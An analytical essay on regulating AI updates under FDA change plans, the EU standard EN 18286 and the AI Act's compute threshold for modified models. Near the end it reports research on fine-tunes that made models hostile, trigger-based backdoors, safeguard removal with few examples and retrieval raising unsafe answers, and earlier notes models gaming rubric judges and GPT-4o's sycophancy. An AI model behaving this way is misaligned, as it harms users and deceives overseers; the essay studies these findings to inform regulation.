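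The overall targets are fixed, but if each version's subgroup results only have to come close to those of the version before, performance for a subgroup such as women under fifty could slip a little with every update. The FDA recommends testing against both the original and the latest version, which would prevent this if the manufacturer also did so for subgroups.

Hospitals may find it hard to check such details. The FDA recommends that a device's public summary describe the planned changes, the testing methods, the performance requirements and how users will hear about updates, but it doesn't require this, and manufacturers may leave out trade secrets. A hospital that buys the monitor might learn that a plan exists but not that it lets the manufacturer lower the monitor's sensitivity by three points. An intensive care unit with few nurses would want to know that.

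### Changes that nobody can list

A plan can cover only the changes its manufacturer foresaw. In the FDA's hypothetical example of skin-lesion software, the manufacturer expected doctors to use newer phones, so its plan sets minimum camera specifications, and any phone that meets them can qualify after testing. The manufacturer did not foresee thermographic cameras, which record heat, or a version that patients use without a doctor, so both need new submissions. The patient version might run the same model, but it would bring risks the plan does not address, such as a patient wrongly concluding from the result that a mole is harmless.

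Plans work best where the manufacturer can describe the acceptable result without knowing exactly how the software will change. The monitor's manufacturer does not know what its retrained model will look like, but it can specify the sensitivity and false-alarm rate the model must have. It could not have set such requirements for predicting instability, because it didn't know that the model would develop that ability. Unexpected changes can also be harmful. A retrained model could keep its sensitivity and reduce false alarms but begin sounding the alarm 20 minutes later, and it would still pass a protocol that measured only sensitivity and false alarms. The guidance asks manufacturers to check that properties outside the planned change still meet their specifications, but this would catch the delay only if the specifications covered the alarm's timing.

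Neither the plan nor the AI Act's definition covers drift, because nobody has modified the device. The FDA expects manufacturers to monitor safety and performance over time, and a plan can make drift a trigger for retraining. But a manufacturer can skip a planned modification without deviating from its plan. It still has a general duty to keep the device safe, although an inspector would find compliance with that duty much harder to measure than compliance with a limit of 87%.

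### Rented models and free-text answers

These difficulties are greater for generative AI, which writes text or produces images instead of choosing from a fixed set of outputs. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (April 2026) reported that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI device. On 18 August the agency published a discussion paper on how it might regulate such devices, with 26 questions for the public. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) stresses that the discussion paper is neither policy nor draft guidance.

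Many generative devices will probably use a general-purpose model from an outside supplier. For example, the manufacturer of a tool that drafts chest X-ray reports might want a plan that lets it adopt the supplier's next model. The plan's protocol should describe the model, specify which parts may change and justify any change in architecture, but only the supplier has this information. The manufacturer also has to keep its test data separate from the training data. If it tests the tool on published X-rays, it can't be sure that the supplier didn't train the model on them. If the supplier did, the test would overstate how well the tool does with new patients.

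The FDA's proposed remedy is a "device master file". The supplier would voluntarily give the agency confidential information about its model, which reviewers could consult when assessing a device built on it. Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc, a lawyer quoted in Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026), compares this to a drug capsule. The capsule's maker may not want to reveal its ingredients to the drug company, but the FDA needs to know them. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), a file would not authorise the model for use in any device, and the manufacturer would still have to show independently that its device is safe and effective.

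The capsule comparison is helpful, but it fails for updates. A capsule that a patient has already bought does not change, whereas a supplier can alter a hosted model while many hospitals are using it. The file would help only if it described the version the device was running, and outsiders generally cannot verify which version a supplier is serving. A manufacturer could avoid this problem by running a fixed copy of an open-weight model on its own servers. It would then decide when to change the model, and could test each replacement as it would any retrained version.

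Free-text answers are also hard to measure. An alarm either detects an unstable episode or misses it, so sensitivity is easy to define. But two radiologists may describe the same X-ray in different words and both be right, while a fluent draft may omit a small tumour. A manufacturer can have doctors grade the drafts, which is slow and costly, or have another language model grade them.

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) examines the second option. It cites evidence that models trained against medical scoring rubrics can learn to exploit them, and that judges from different model families share errors, so adding a second judge may not reveal the first one's mistakes. If a judge's supplier updates it and the scores rise, the manufacturer may also conclude that the device has improved when only the grading has changed. The paper acknowledges that much of this evidence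 is new and needs further testing.

The FDA's guidance on change plans requires a justified way of determining correct answers, but it sets no thresholds for language models that act as judges. The agency expects human adjudicators to be independent, and according to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, the 2026 discussion paper extends this expectation to language models in the same role. The discussion paper also suggests that manufacturers could benchmark a device again after modifying it, but it does not specify what evidence is necessary when a manufacturer chose an update because a judge model rated it higher. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes that the manufacturer document an independent clinical evaluation of any such update as part of the plan's protocol. This seems right, since otherwise the same model could be used both to help select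 the update and to certify that it was good.

A manufacturer could also check some of the free text with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the draft mentions a collapsed lung visible on the X-ray. It could then set a sensitivity limit for each finding, much as the monitor's manufacturer does for unstable episodes. But a list of findings covers only the errors that somebody thought to include. A new model might find every collapsed lung but start recommending unnecessary scans, much as GPT-4o passed its tests but became sycophantic.

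The FDA is still consulting. Covington (2026) explains that one idea in the discussion paper is to rank generative devices by how strongly they direct the user or act by themselves, and by how serious a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports this approach in principle. It was one of more than 500 responses, and RAPS's *GenAI* says their advice varied widely. The FDA could use such a ranking to decide how much evidence to demand for an update, but somebody would still have to decide how to score the drafts.

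### A recalibrated score in a hospital

CERRE's hospital example raises a problem that the American scheme would share. A vendor recalibrates its surgical risk score within its change plan, and a ward monitor that uses the score may then perform worse. The monitor sets a tight alarm threshold for high-risk patients and a looser one for low-risk patients, so that nurses do not get too many alarms. Two more systems are involved, and all four come from different vendors. An anaesthesia adviser uses the score to suggest doses more cautiously for high-risk patients, and the fourth system uses the monitor's output to help allocate beds and decide who can go home.

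A more accurate score could do harm, as these invented figures show. The ward monitor's vendor tested the loose alarm setting on 1,000 patients whom the old score had rated low-risk. Twenty of them deteriorated, and the alarm caught 18, or 90%. The new score correctly moves 200 elderly patients, whose risk the old score had overestimated, into the low-risk group. Five of them deteriorate, but their pulse and blood pressure change less than a younger person's would, so the loose setting catches only two. The alarm now catches 20 of 25 cases, or 80%. The tight setting, which the elderly patients had before, might have caught four of their five cases.

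The anaesthesia adviser has a similar problem. It may now be less cautious with some frail patients, because its vendor set its level of caution using the old score. The recalibrated score may also rate a few patients higher than anyone in the adviser's test data, so the adviser has to suggest a dose from a value its vendor never tested. If the ward monitor underestimates how likely a patient is to deteriorate, the fourth system may help send her home too early.

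Under US rules, probably none of the vendors would have to file a new submission, because the risk score's vendor would have followed its plan and the others would have changed nothing. The impact assessment covers effects on the same product's other functions and hardware, but it does not clearly cover effects on another company's alarm. The FDA comes closest to addressing this in an appendix, where it asks whether the manufacturer needs to test the software together with other equipment, for example when the software's output affects other devices. A careful vendor would take this question seriously, but it may not know which systems in each hospital use its score.

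The hospital does know, or could find out, and it should receive notice of the update. The same appendix asks manufacturers whether users can opt out of an update and whether earlier patients' data can be run through the new model. If both are possible, the hospital could score last year's patients with both the old and new models, feed the scores to the ward monitor and count the missed cases before accepting the update. A large teaching hospital with its own data scientists could reasonably do this, but a small hospital would probably just install the update.

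The vendors of the dependent systems are better placed to deal with this, because each could do the work once for all its customers. The ward monitor's vendor could specify which versions of the risk score it has tested, much as the skin-lesion software specifies which cameras it accepts. If the score's vendor also attached a version number to every score, the monitor could detect an untested version and use the tight alarm setting for every patient until the monitor's vendor had tested it. Nurses would get more false alarms until then.

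## EN 18286: the European quality standard's rules on change

Unlike the FDA, EU authorities do not have to approve a provider's plans for future updates before most high-risk systems go on sale. How precisely the provider must write those plans therefore matters, and the AI Act leaves much of that to technical standards. The main one is EN 18286, a quality management standard that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published in 2026.

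EN 18286 was written for Article 17 of the EU AI Act, which requires every provider of a high-risk AI system to have a quality management system. The article covers data management, risk management, monitoring after sale, the reporting of serious incidents, and testing before, during and after development. It also requires a strategy for complying with the law, including procedures for managing modifications to the AI system.

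### Why Europe wrote its own standard

In May 2023, the Commission asked for standards to support the Act. ISO 9001 was already in wide use, and ISO/IEC 42001 came out that December, so adopting one of them would have been quicker than writing a new one. According to Adam Leon Smith's newsletter post *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the final text of the Act. CEN has since adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, but following it creates no presumption of compliance with the Act.

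One difference is that in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft released for public comment, "quality" means compliance with the Act, including its protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. Smith notes that this surprises many people who don't know quality management in regulated industries. Other standards define quality partly by customers' expectations. But a bank that buys credit scores may be satisfied with scores that turn away too many reliable young borrowers, as long as few of the people it accepts default. Such a standard does little for those borrowers, because they aren't the customers.

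The draft also gives the provider less choice than ISO/IEC 42001, which lets providers select their own controls. According to Smith, a standard written for the Act may not allow this. That makes sense, because a provider that could drop awkward requirements and still claim the legal presumption of conformity would in effect be exempting itself from part of the law.

In a webinar, BSI (2026) described the two standards as "same family, different object". The draft defines the scope of a quality management system as a set of AI systems, within stated boundaries. The systems share general procedures, but the provider must keep requirements, test results and technical documentation for each one. If the provider adds a system or substantially modifies one, it must assess whether its procedures need a review.

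### From draft to Official Journal

The public enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, and the final vote closed on 11 June. The standard was published in July. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates the adoption to 12 July, and the British edition was out by 23 July, according to BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026). The 4 August publication date in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry from June, was a forecast.

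EN 18286 is a harmonised standard, which is a European standard written at the Commission's request. These standards gain legal effect when the Commission cites them in the EU's Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert dates the citation of EN 18286 to 14 October 2026, and Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced it on 19 October. Authorities must now presume that a provider following the relevant clauses meets the corresponding parts of Article 17, unless they find evidence to the contrary.

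Using the standard is voluntary, and the presumption of conformity mainly concerns the management system. A credit-scoring company with exemplary procedures would still have to show separately that its score is accurate enough. CEN and CENELEC planned other standards for accuracy, bias, data and risk management.

The clauses described below come from the October 2025 draft, and the published rules on change may differ in detail. The scope statement did change, and the later version, quoted by iTeh Standards, describes the standard as "primarily intended" for organisations supplying high-risk systems and no longer mentions improving the management system.

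### Clause 9.3, step by step

Clause 9.3 begins by requiring the provider to run a process that controls planned changes and reviews the consequences of unintended ones. This is close to clause 8.1 of ISO/IEC 42001, but CEN-CENELEC added that the process is for changes that "can result in a substantial modification". A narrow reading would let a provider skip the process for any change it thinks could never be substantial. The provider would then have to decide whether a change could be substantial, which is the hardest question, before starting the process.

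The next step closes most of that gap by requiring the provider to review the consequences of planned and unintended changes, with no such qualification, using the risk management system that the Act requires. The provider must also keep the AI system under "recurrent review" to make sure the risks are still acceptable, and must promptly identify any change in them.

This duty should cover drift, which the Act's definition of substantial modification leaves out. If interest rates double and the credit score starts to misjudge people with variable-rate mortgages, the provider should notice the new risk even though its software hasn't changed. The draft sets no interval for the reviews, but a review every two years would hardly be frequent enough to identify risks promptly.

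After identifying a change, the provider must act where necessary on any harm to the system's "quality", meaning its compliance with the law. It must also address any risk that it had not documented and accepted at the previous conformity assessment, and any gaps in its monitoring. If these rules had applied to GPT-4o, the missing test for sycophancy would have been a gap in monitoring.

The reference to the previous conformity assessment is probably the most useful part of the clause, because it sets a baseline, which ISO/IEC 42001 lacks. The provider must compare the risks of the tenth version with those it accepted when it last assessed the system.

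Vague wording in the first risk assessment would weaken this comparison. If a provider had accepted that "accuracy may vary between age groups", it could argue that this already documented a gap of ten percentage points. The better reading is that the gap was not documented, because the draft defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and a wider gap makes the harm more probable.

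### Changes planned in advance

Clause 9.3.4, on pre-determined changes, can apply to systems that keep learning after sale and to "other situations", which seems to include retraining by engineers. The technical documentation can contain:

- a description of the changes and their expected effect on performance;
- a way of telling versions apart, so that a regulator does not judge one version by the documents for another;
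- a step-by-step procedure for each change, with the data, the test methods and numerical limits or other measures for accepting the result;
- an impact assessment, including how one change affects another and what all of them do together.

These contents closely resemble those of an FDA change plan, but the FDA can refuse a plan that lacks them. In European standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" only a possibility, and clause 9.3.4 contains no "shall". A provider could therefore conform to the draft with a plan that set no limits, or with no plan at all. The annex that lists the clauses creating the legal presumption includes 9.3.1 to 9.3.3 but not 9.3.4, so even a provider that fully followed 9.3.4 would get no presumption that its planned changes can go ahead without a new assessment.

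Other rules make this stricter than it looks. Annex IV of the Act requires the technical documentation to describe any pre-determined changes in detail. Clause 8.4 of the draft requires the provider to validate a system before releasing it, "including modifications that are not substantial modifications", and to document limits or other suitable measures for accepting the results. Clause 8.4 does use "shall", and the annex lists it.

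Under the draft EN 18286, every update needs an acceptance test. But the provider does not have to set the limits for later versions when it assesses the first, and a limit set the week before a release is much easier to meet than one set at the first assessment.

### Versions, suppliers and thresholds

The provider has to know which version of a system is running to compare it with the assessed baseline. Clause 9.1 requires the provider to identify each version clearly, link it to its instructions, documentation and test evidence, and trace it to every company in the supply chain that received it from the provider. A name that stays the same across versions, such as "deepseek-chat", would not be enough.

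The provider should also link each version to the versions of its components, "such as software or specific AI models", and to datasets. This part is only a recommendation, and its examples do not include prompts. A provider that numbers only its software releases could rewrite the prompt several times without changing the version number.

Clause 9.2 requires the provider to select suppliers by documented criteria, monitor them, verify what they deliver, and keep supplied parts within the control of its quality management system. The draft also recommends that the provider tell suppliers about its requirements, including the disclosure of vulnerabilities, but it does not list advance notice of changes. The duty of control arguably implies such notice, because a provider has little control over a model that someone else can replace without warning. A large supplier may still refuse to give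 a small customer any notice, and the provider then has to keep testing what it receives or find another supplier.

Clause 9.4 covers monitoring after sale. Its last part, 9.4.7, requires the provider to define, as applicable, what counts as a breach of its quality objectives, which could be a single event, several events within a set period, or a gradual shift in performance. The provider can also define a tolerance within which crossing a threshold is still acceptable. For example, the credit-scoring company could set a threshold of four percentage points but tolerate five for up to a month. That may be reasonable when the data are noisy, but it lets the company choose a tolerance as well as a threshold.

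Clause 9.4 also requires the provider to consider, where relevant, how its system interacts with other AI systems. In the hospital example, this would give the vendor of the surgical risk score a reason to find out which other systems use the score.

### A credit score retrained every quarter

Suppose the credit-scoring company retrains its model every quarter and documents this in its first conformity assessment. Scoring individuals' creditworthiness is on the Act's high-risk list, and the company carries out the assessment itself. The figures here are invented.

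The plan sets a minimum for overall accuracy. The company measures this by taking random pairs of borrowers, one who repaid and one who defaulted, and counting how often the model gives the better score to the one who repaid. It doesn't use the share of correct predictions because most borrowers repay, so a model that predicted repayment for everybody would usually be right without identifying any defaults. Random guessing would get 50% of the pairs right. The first version gets 80%, and the plan requires at least 78%.

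The company also measures what share of borrowers who repaid had scores below a typical bank's cut-off, since a bank relying on the score would have refused them. This share may be at most four percentage points higher for people under 30 than for older people.

| | Limit | First version | Spring retraining | Summer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | At least 78% | 80% | 81% | 82% |
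| Reliable borrowers refused, under 30 | None | 12.0% | 11.8% | 12.7% |
| Reliable borrowers refused, 30 and over | None | 9.0% | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Gap between the groups | At most 4 points | 3.0 points | 3.5 points | 5.2 points |
| Result | | Baseline | May ship | Blocked |

The spring version passes. The company records the results, gives the version a new number, updates the documents, tells the banks and releases it.

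The summer version ranks borrowers better than either of the others. If a fifth of reliable borrowers are under 30, it would refuse 8.5% of reliable borrowers overall, compared with 9.6% for the first version. But only older people benefit, and younger people do slightly worse than before. The company keeps using the spring version while it looks for the cause, which might be a shortage of young borrowers in the latest data. If the plan had set limits only on overall accuracy, the summer version would have been released.

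The company could raise the limit to six points, since the draft lets it revise its documents with suitable internal approval. But the first assessment did not include the new limit, so the company could hardly claim to have foreseen a gap of 5.2 points. If it released the summer version, it would very probably have to assess the system again.

Even the spring result is uncertain. If the company tested 10,000 borrowers who had repaid, 2,000 of them under 30, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 2.0 to 5.0 points. The rule for the FDA's patient monitor, which requires the test to exclude a result beyond the limit, would have blocked this version too. To pass that rule with the same measured gap, the company would need to test nearly ten times as many borrowers. The draft does not set a level of confidence, so either rule would satisfy it.

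The test also leaves out people who were refused a loan, because the company has repayment records only for people who got one. If banks have been refusing too many young applicants for years, those applicants do not appear in the figures.

The score relies partly on a rented language model that sorts the payments on applicants' bank statements into categories such as rent, wages and gambling. In August the supplier replaces this model without telling anyone, a change the plan does not cover. The new model is better at most categories but counts transfers to relatives abroad as debt repayments, so applicants who send this money appear to be in debt and their scores fall. Nobody has retrained the scoring model, and its version number is the same as in July.

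For the credit-scoring company this is an unintended change, so clauses 9.3.2 and 9.3.3 apply. It must review the consequences, deal with a risk it had never documented, and improve its monitoring. But first it has to notice the change, and its accuracy figures won't help much because it may take a year to find out who defaults. It would notice the change sooner if it sent the rented model the same few hundred labelled payments every day, or watched for sudden shifts in the average scores of particular groups. The draft requires procedures for identifying changes in risk promptly but leaves the company to devise these checks.

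If the supplier still offers the old model, the company can go back to it. Otherwise it has to decide whether the update is a substantial modification of its own system. It probably is, because the change was not foreseen in the first assessment and the company no longer has evidence that the score is fair to people with relatives abroad. The company would then need a new assessment because of its supplier's update, and the banks would keep using the altered score in the meantime unless the company suspended the service.

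### What the draft adds to ISO/IEC 42001

An inspector would have much more to check under the draft than under ISO/IEC 42001. The provider must review its changes, validate every modified version before release and compare the risks with those it accepted at the last conformity assessment. If an inspector found the summer version in use, she could point to the failed test and the clause that required the test. The provider must also be able to tell her which version each bank received.

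The draft gives much less guidance on how strict the limits should be. The company in the example chose the four-point limit, the age groups, the cut-off and the size of the test. A competitor could allow eight points, or compare only men and women, and claim the same presumption under Article 17. Smith is right that the provider can't choose which requirements apply, but the provider still chooses most of the numbers used to meet them.

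EN 18286 covers every sector, and no single limit would suit both credit scoring and exam marking. The separate standards on accuracy and bias may narrow the choice of measures. But the draft describes them mostly as sources of methods and concepts, so they will probably also leave the limits to the provider.

The draft also gives little help in deciding whether a change is substantial. It repeats the Act's definition almost word for word and gives no examples. A provider could follow clause 9.3 fully and still not know whether its update needs a new conformity assessment.

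Some of the praise for the standard comes from organisations that helped produce it. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says the standard "changes everything", a strong claim for a voluntary standard on management procedures. The consumer organisation ANEC contributed to the text from the beginning and pressed for clear requirements. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), consumers will get stronger safeguards against "unsafe, unfair or misleading AI". Whether they do will depend partly on the limits that providers choose.

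The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in how Europe makes these standards. Smith counts 17 organisations with partner or liaison status on the committee, including trade unions and equality bodies, and they could comment on the draft. But a reader of his newsletter had to ask whether people outside the process could see the text anywhere. The committee's choice of "can" over "shall" in clause 9.3.4 affects loan applicants, few of whom could have known the committee was making it.

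## General-purpose models: the one-third compute threshold

EN 18286 and the AI Act's definition of substantial modification apply to AI systems. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which companies build into many systems. Providers must document these models, inform the companies that build on them, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. These duties started on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the office's first formal requests to 24 August 2026.

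Many companies modify a model before using it. If the credit-scoring company had fine-tuned its rented language model to recognise more kinds of payment, it might have become the provider of a new general-purpose model. The Act doesn't specify how large a modification must be to have this effect, so the Commission proposed a threshold in guidelines in July 2025.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

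Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the danger of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The AI Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

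Companies may find it hard to judge whether a modification is "significant", so the guidelines add an indicative threshold based on training compute, the number of operations used in training. A company that modifies a model should expect to count as a provider if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission chose a relative threshold because a larger model needs more compute to learn from the same data. Under a fixed threshold, a modest fine-tune of a huge model could count as significant while a thorough retraining of a small one did not.

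Some developers don't disclose their training compute. If the modifier doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines use a third of a legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. For other models, it is a third of 10^23, the level above which the Commission generally treats a model that produces language as general-purpose. These values are usually lower than a third of the true figure, so a modifier who lacks that figure can become a provider after using less compute.

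The new provider has duties only for its own changes. It must document the modification, and its copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the data it added. Its duties are broader if the original model has systemic risk, because the Commission then presumes that the modified model does too. The new provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

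### The arithmetic

For many language models, training compute is approximately 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. The factor is six because, for each token, training uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations (6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13)), which is below the level for systemic risk. A modifier would reach the one-third threshold at 2.1 × 10^24 operations.

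| Training on top of the 70-billion-parameter model | Operations | How far below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million tokens (6,000 examples of 500 tokens) | 1.3 × 10^18 | 1.7 million times |
| 100 million tokens | 4.2 × 10^19 | 50,000 times |
| 79 billion tokens (the substitute threshold) | 3.3 × 10^22 | 63 times |
| 5 trillion tokens | 2.1 × 10^24 | At the threshold |

The number of parameters is the same before and after, so it cancels out. The modifier therefore crosses the threshold if it trained the model on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. A hundred million tokens is far below the threshold, even though it is about 75 million words, probably more than customers have ever written to the retailer.

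The costs differ by the same factor. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice and rents for $2 an hour. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens would take 29 chip-hours and cost about $58, while reaching the threshold would cost about $2.9 million. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently qualify and calls the criterion primarily forward-looking.

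Near the threshold, the result may depend on how the company counts compute. The guidelines allow estimates to be off by up to 30%, so a company that reported 1.7 × 10^24 operations might have used 2.2 × 10^24. For models with systemic risk, the count generally includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even examples the company threw away. It leaves out tests of the finished model and, if the company trains a model to imitate a larger one, the larger model's original training.

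The guidelines' section on modifiers does not specify whether a company has to add up the compute used in successive modifications. If the company doesn't have to, it could fine-tune a model four times, using a tenth of the original compute each time, without reaching the one-third threshold. There may be another gap just below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations. A company could add 2 × 10^24 operations to a model that took 9 × 10^24. The total would exceed the systemic-risk threshold, but the company would have used less than a third of the original compute, and the original developer would have released a model below the threshold. The Commission could still argue that the systemic risk had changed significantly, which would make the company the provider regardless of the share of compute it used.

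### The original developer's later training

The one-third threshold does not apply to the company that developed the model. The Commission treats the large pre-training run, in which a model acquires its general abilities, as the start of the model's life cycle. Any later training by the developer, or on its behalf, belongs to the same model, even after release. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the final text makes this explicit. A developer could therefore retrain the model using half the original compute and still have the same model, while a customer who did that would probably have a new one.

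This is less lenient than it looks, because the developer already has the duties that the customer would acquire. The developer must keep its documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, assess that risk continuously. The threshold determines when responsibility for a change passes to someone else.

The life-cycle rule makes a bigger difference for older models. Providers that supplied a model before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the guidelines extend this to the model's entire life cycle. A developer could apparently retrain an old model heavily in 2026 and keep the later deadline. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), a guest article by compliance professionals, points out that a customer who substantially modifies such a model may have duties at once, while the original developer, whose information the customer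 needs, may not have to comply until 2027.

It can also be unclear who made the modification. Many developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model through a programming interface. The customer chooses the training examples, but the developer runs the training and keeps the resulting weights (parameter values). The European Commission would decide such cases individually and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. If the developer counts as the modifier, the customer's fine-tune is part of the lifecycle of the developer's own model.

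### Small fine-tunes with broad effects

A compute threshold makes sense if more training generally means a bigger change in the model, but several experiments have produced broad changes with very little training.

The best-known study is *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans and dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate was lower on a broader set of questions, so 20% is not an estimate for ordinary conversations.

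*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, recounts that the effect did not appear in the controls, which used either secure code or insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The insecure code alone therefore can't explain the result. The model seems to have learned something more general from examples in which the assistant harmed a user who trusted it.

Fine-tuning on each of the three datasets required a similar amount of compute, but only one dataset produced a hostile model. Betley and colleagues also found that fewer distinct examples of insecure code caused less misalignment, even with the same number of training steps. A lower compute threshold would cover the harmless fine-tunes along with the harmful one.

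Later work made the effect easier to produce. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, used narrow datasets such as bad medical advice. Up to 40% of the resulting models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared in a model with only half a billion parameters. An extended version of the original study, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reported misaligned answers in up to 50% of cases.

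Small fine-tunes can also undo the damage. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its good behaviour. That repair would be far below the threshold too. This helps a company that notices the problem, but Betley and colleagues also trained a model that misbehaved only when a prompt contained a particular trigger. A company that tested that model without the trigger would have missed the misbehaviour.

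A retailer is unlikely to train its assistant on sabotaged code or the other unusual data that emergent misalignment requires, but ordinary data can also weaken a model's safeguards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards with ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. When they instead fine-tuned it on a popular public dataset of harmless instructions, the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from under 6% to over 30%. Developers have improved their safeguards since 2023, so these rates may not hold for current models. But a company that fine-tunes a model on its own customer conversations still has good reason to repeat the safety tests afterwards.

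The legal test refers to generality, capabilities and systemic risk, so it might not cover these changes even if someone measured them perfectly. A model that starts recommending violence can still do the same tasks about as well, so its generality and capabilities have hardly changed. The Act also defines systemic risk as specific to models with the most advanced capabilities, which the 70-billion-parameter model presumably lacks. A fine-tune could therefore make that model much more dangerous to its users without meeting any of the three conditions. If a model has systemic risk, the Commission could more easily argue that removing its safeguards changes that risk significantly.

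### Retrieval and prompts

A company can also change a model's answers without using any training compute. The retailer's assistant does this by retrieving help pages and adding them to the prompt.

Bang An, Shiyue Zhang and Mark Dredze tested how retrieval affects safety in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025). They asked eleven models more than 5,000 harmful questions, with and without documents from Wikipedia. Eight of the eleven gave more unsafe answers with retrieval. For Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Models sometimes gave unsafe answers even when the documents were harmless, so a company can't solve the problem just by checking its documents.

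This means that the results of a safety test on the model alone may not carry over to a system that uses retrieval, so a retailer would need to test the model and retrieval together. The rate of one unsafe answer in eleven would not apply to ordinary use of a retailer's assistant, since hardly any customers ask it how to make a weapon.

Companies seem to assume that retrieval and prompts leave the risk unchanged. Endal and colleagues describe an IT company that sells access to chatbots built on GPT-4, with its own prompts and its customers' documents. The company concluded that it was not a model provider because it believed such limited changes did not significantly alter the model's risk. The Swiss company Unique AI, which serves banks and insurers, uses retrieval and chains of prompts without altering the underlying model. It reached a similar conclusion after obtaining a legal opinion.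 Both conclusions seem right under the guidelines, which mainly concern further training. But the IT company's belief about risk is an empirical claim that would need a test to support it.

The same article reports a different classification by the researchers Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg. They treat fine-tuning as a substantial modification, along with training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, removing safeguards by manipulating parameters, and changing the architecture. In their view, a change is probably insubstantial if it leaves the risk profile, architecture, generality and purpose the same. Their classification fits the experimental results on small fine-tunes more closely, but it could classify as providers thousands of small companies whose fine-tuning did no harm.

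### The case for a crude threshold

The Commission can answer that a company needs to know quickly and cheaply whether the rules apply to it. Anyone who has fine-tuned a model can estimate the number of tokens used, but testing for a significant change in behaviour takes expertise and money. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson said that many European businesses modify existing models and that small modifications should not leave them "unduly burdened". If every such business had to prove its fine-tune harmless, many would probably give up fine-tuning, including fine-tuning that makes a model safer.

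*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study commissioned by the Commission's research centre, describes two ways to measure directly how much a model has changed. An assessor can compare the capability profiles of the original and modified models, or compare their answers to the same individual questions. The second method can reveal more, since two models may each get 80% of a test right while failing on different questions. The study also considers proxies such as compute and the amount of data. It recommends experiments to test how well each proxy predicts changes in behaviour, and leaves the choice of a threshold to policymakers.

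Pacchiardi and colleagues also know of no technique for calculating in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model, and they doubt that one will appear soon. Betley's controls illustrate the difficulty, because the effect depended on what the examples implied about the assistant. Developers therefore need to test a model even after a small fine-tune, rather than rely on a compute figure.

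The threshold also has limited importance because most of the duties it triggers involve paperwork. If the fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter model had crossed it, the new provider would have had to describe the modification and summarise the new data, but no rule would have required it to check whether the model had become hostile. The description might have warned a careful customer, but the data would have looked like ordinary programming exercises. Crossing the threshold matters more for models with systemic risk, because it brings a duty to test for danger. For those models, the fact that a few examples can remove safeguards is a strong argument against relying on compute.

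Other parts of the Act cover many harmful uses regardless of compute. If the fine-tuned model ranks job applicants, the recruitment tool has to meet the high-risk requirements once they apply. These requirements address harm to applicants more directly, since the whole tool, not just the model, causes that harm.

They don't cover the retailer's assistant or most chatbots that people use for company or advice, because these are not high-risk. Someone may also fine-tune an open-weight model and publish only the weights. If the modification is small, the publisher is not the model's provider under the guidelines, and it may not have supplied an AI system either. Hundreds of companies could then build on a model whose changes nobody had a duty to test or document.

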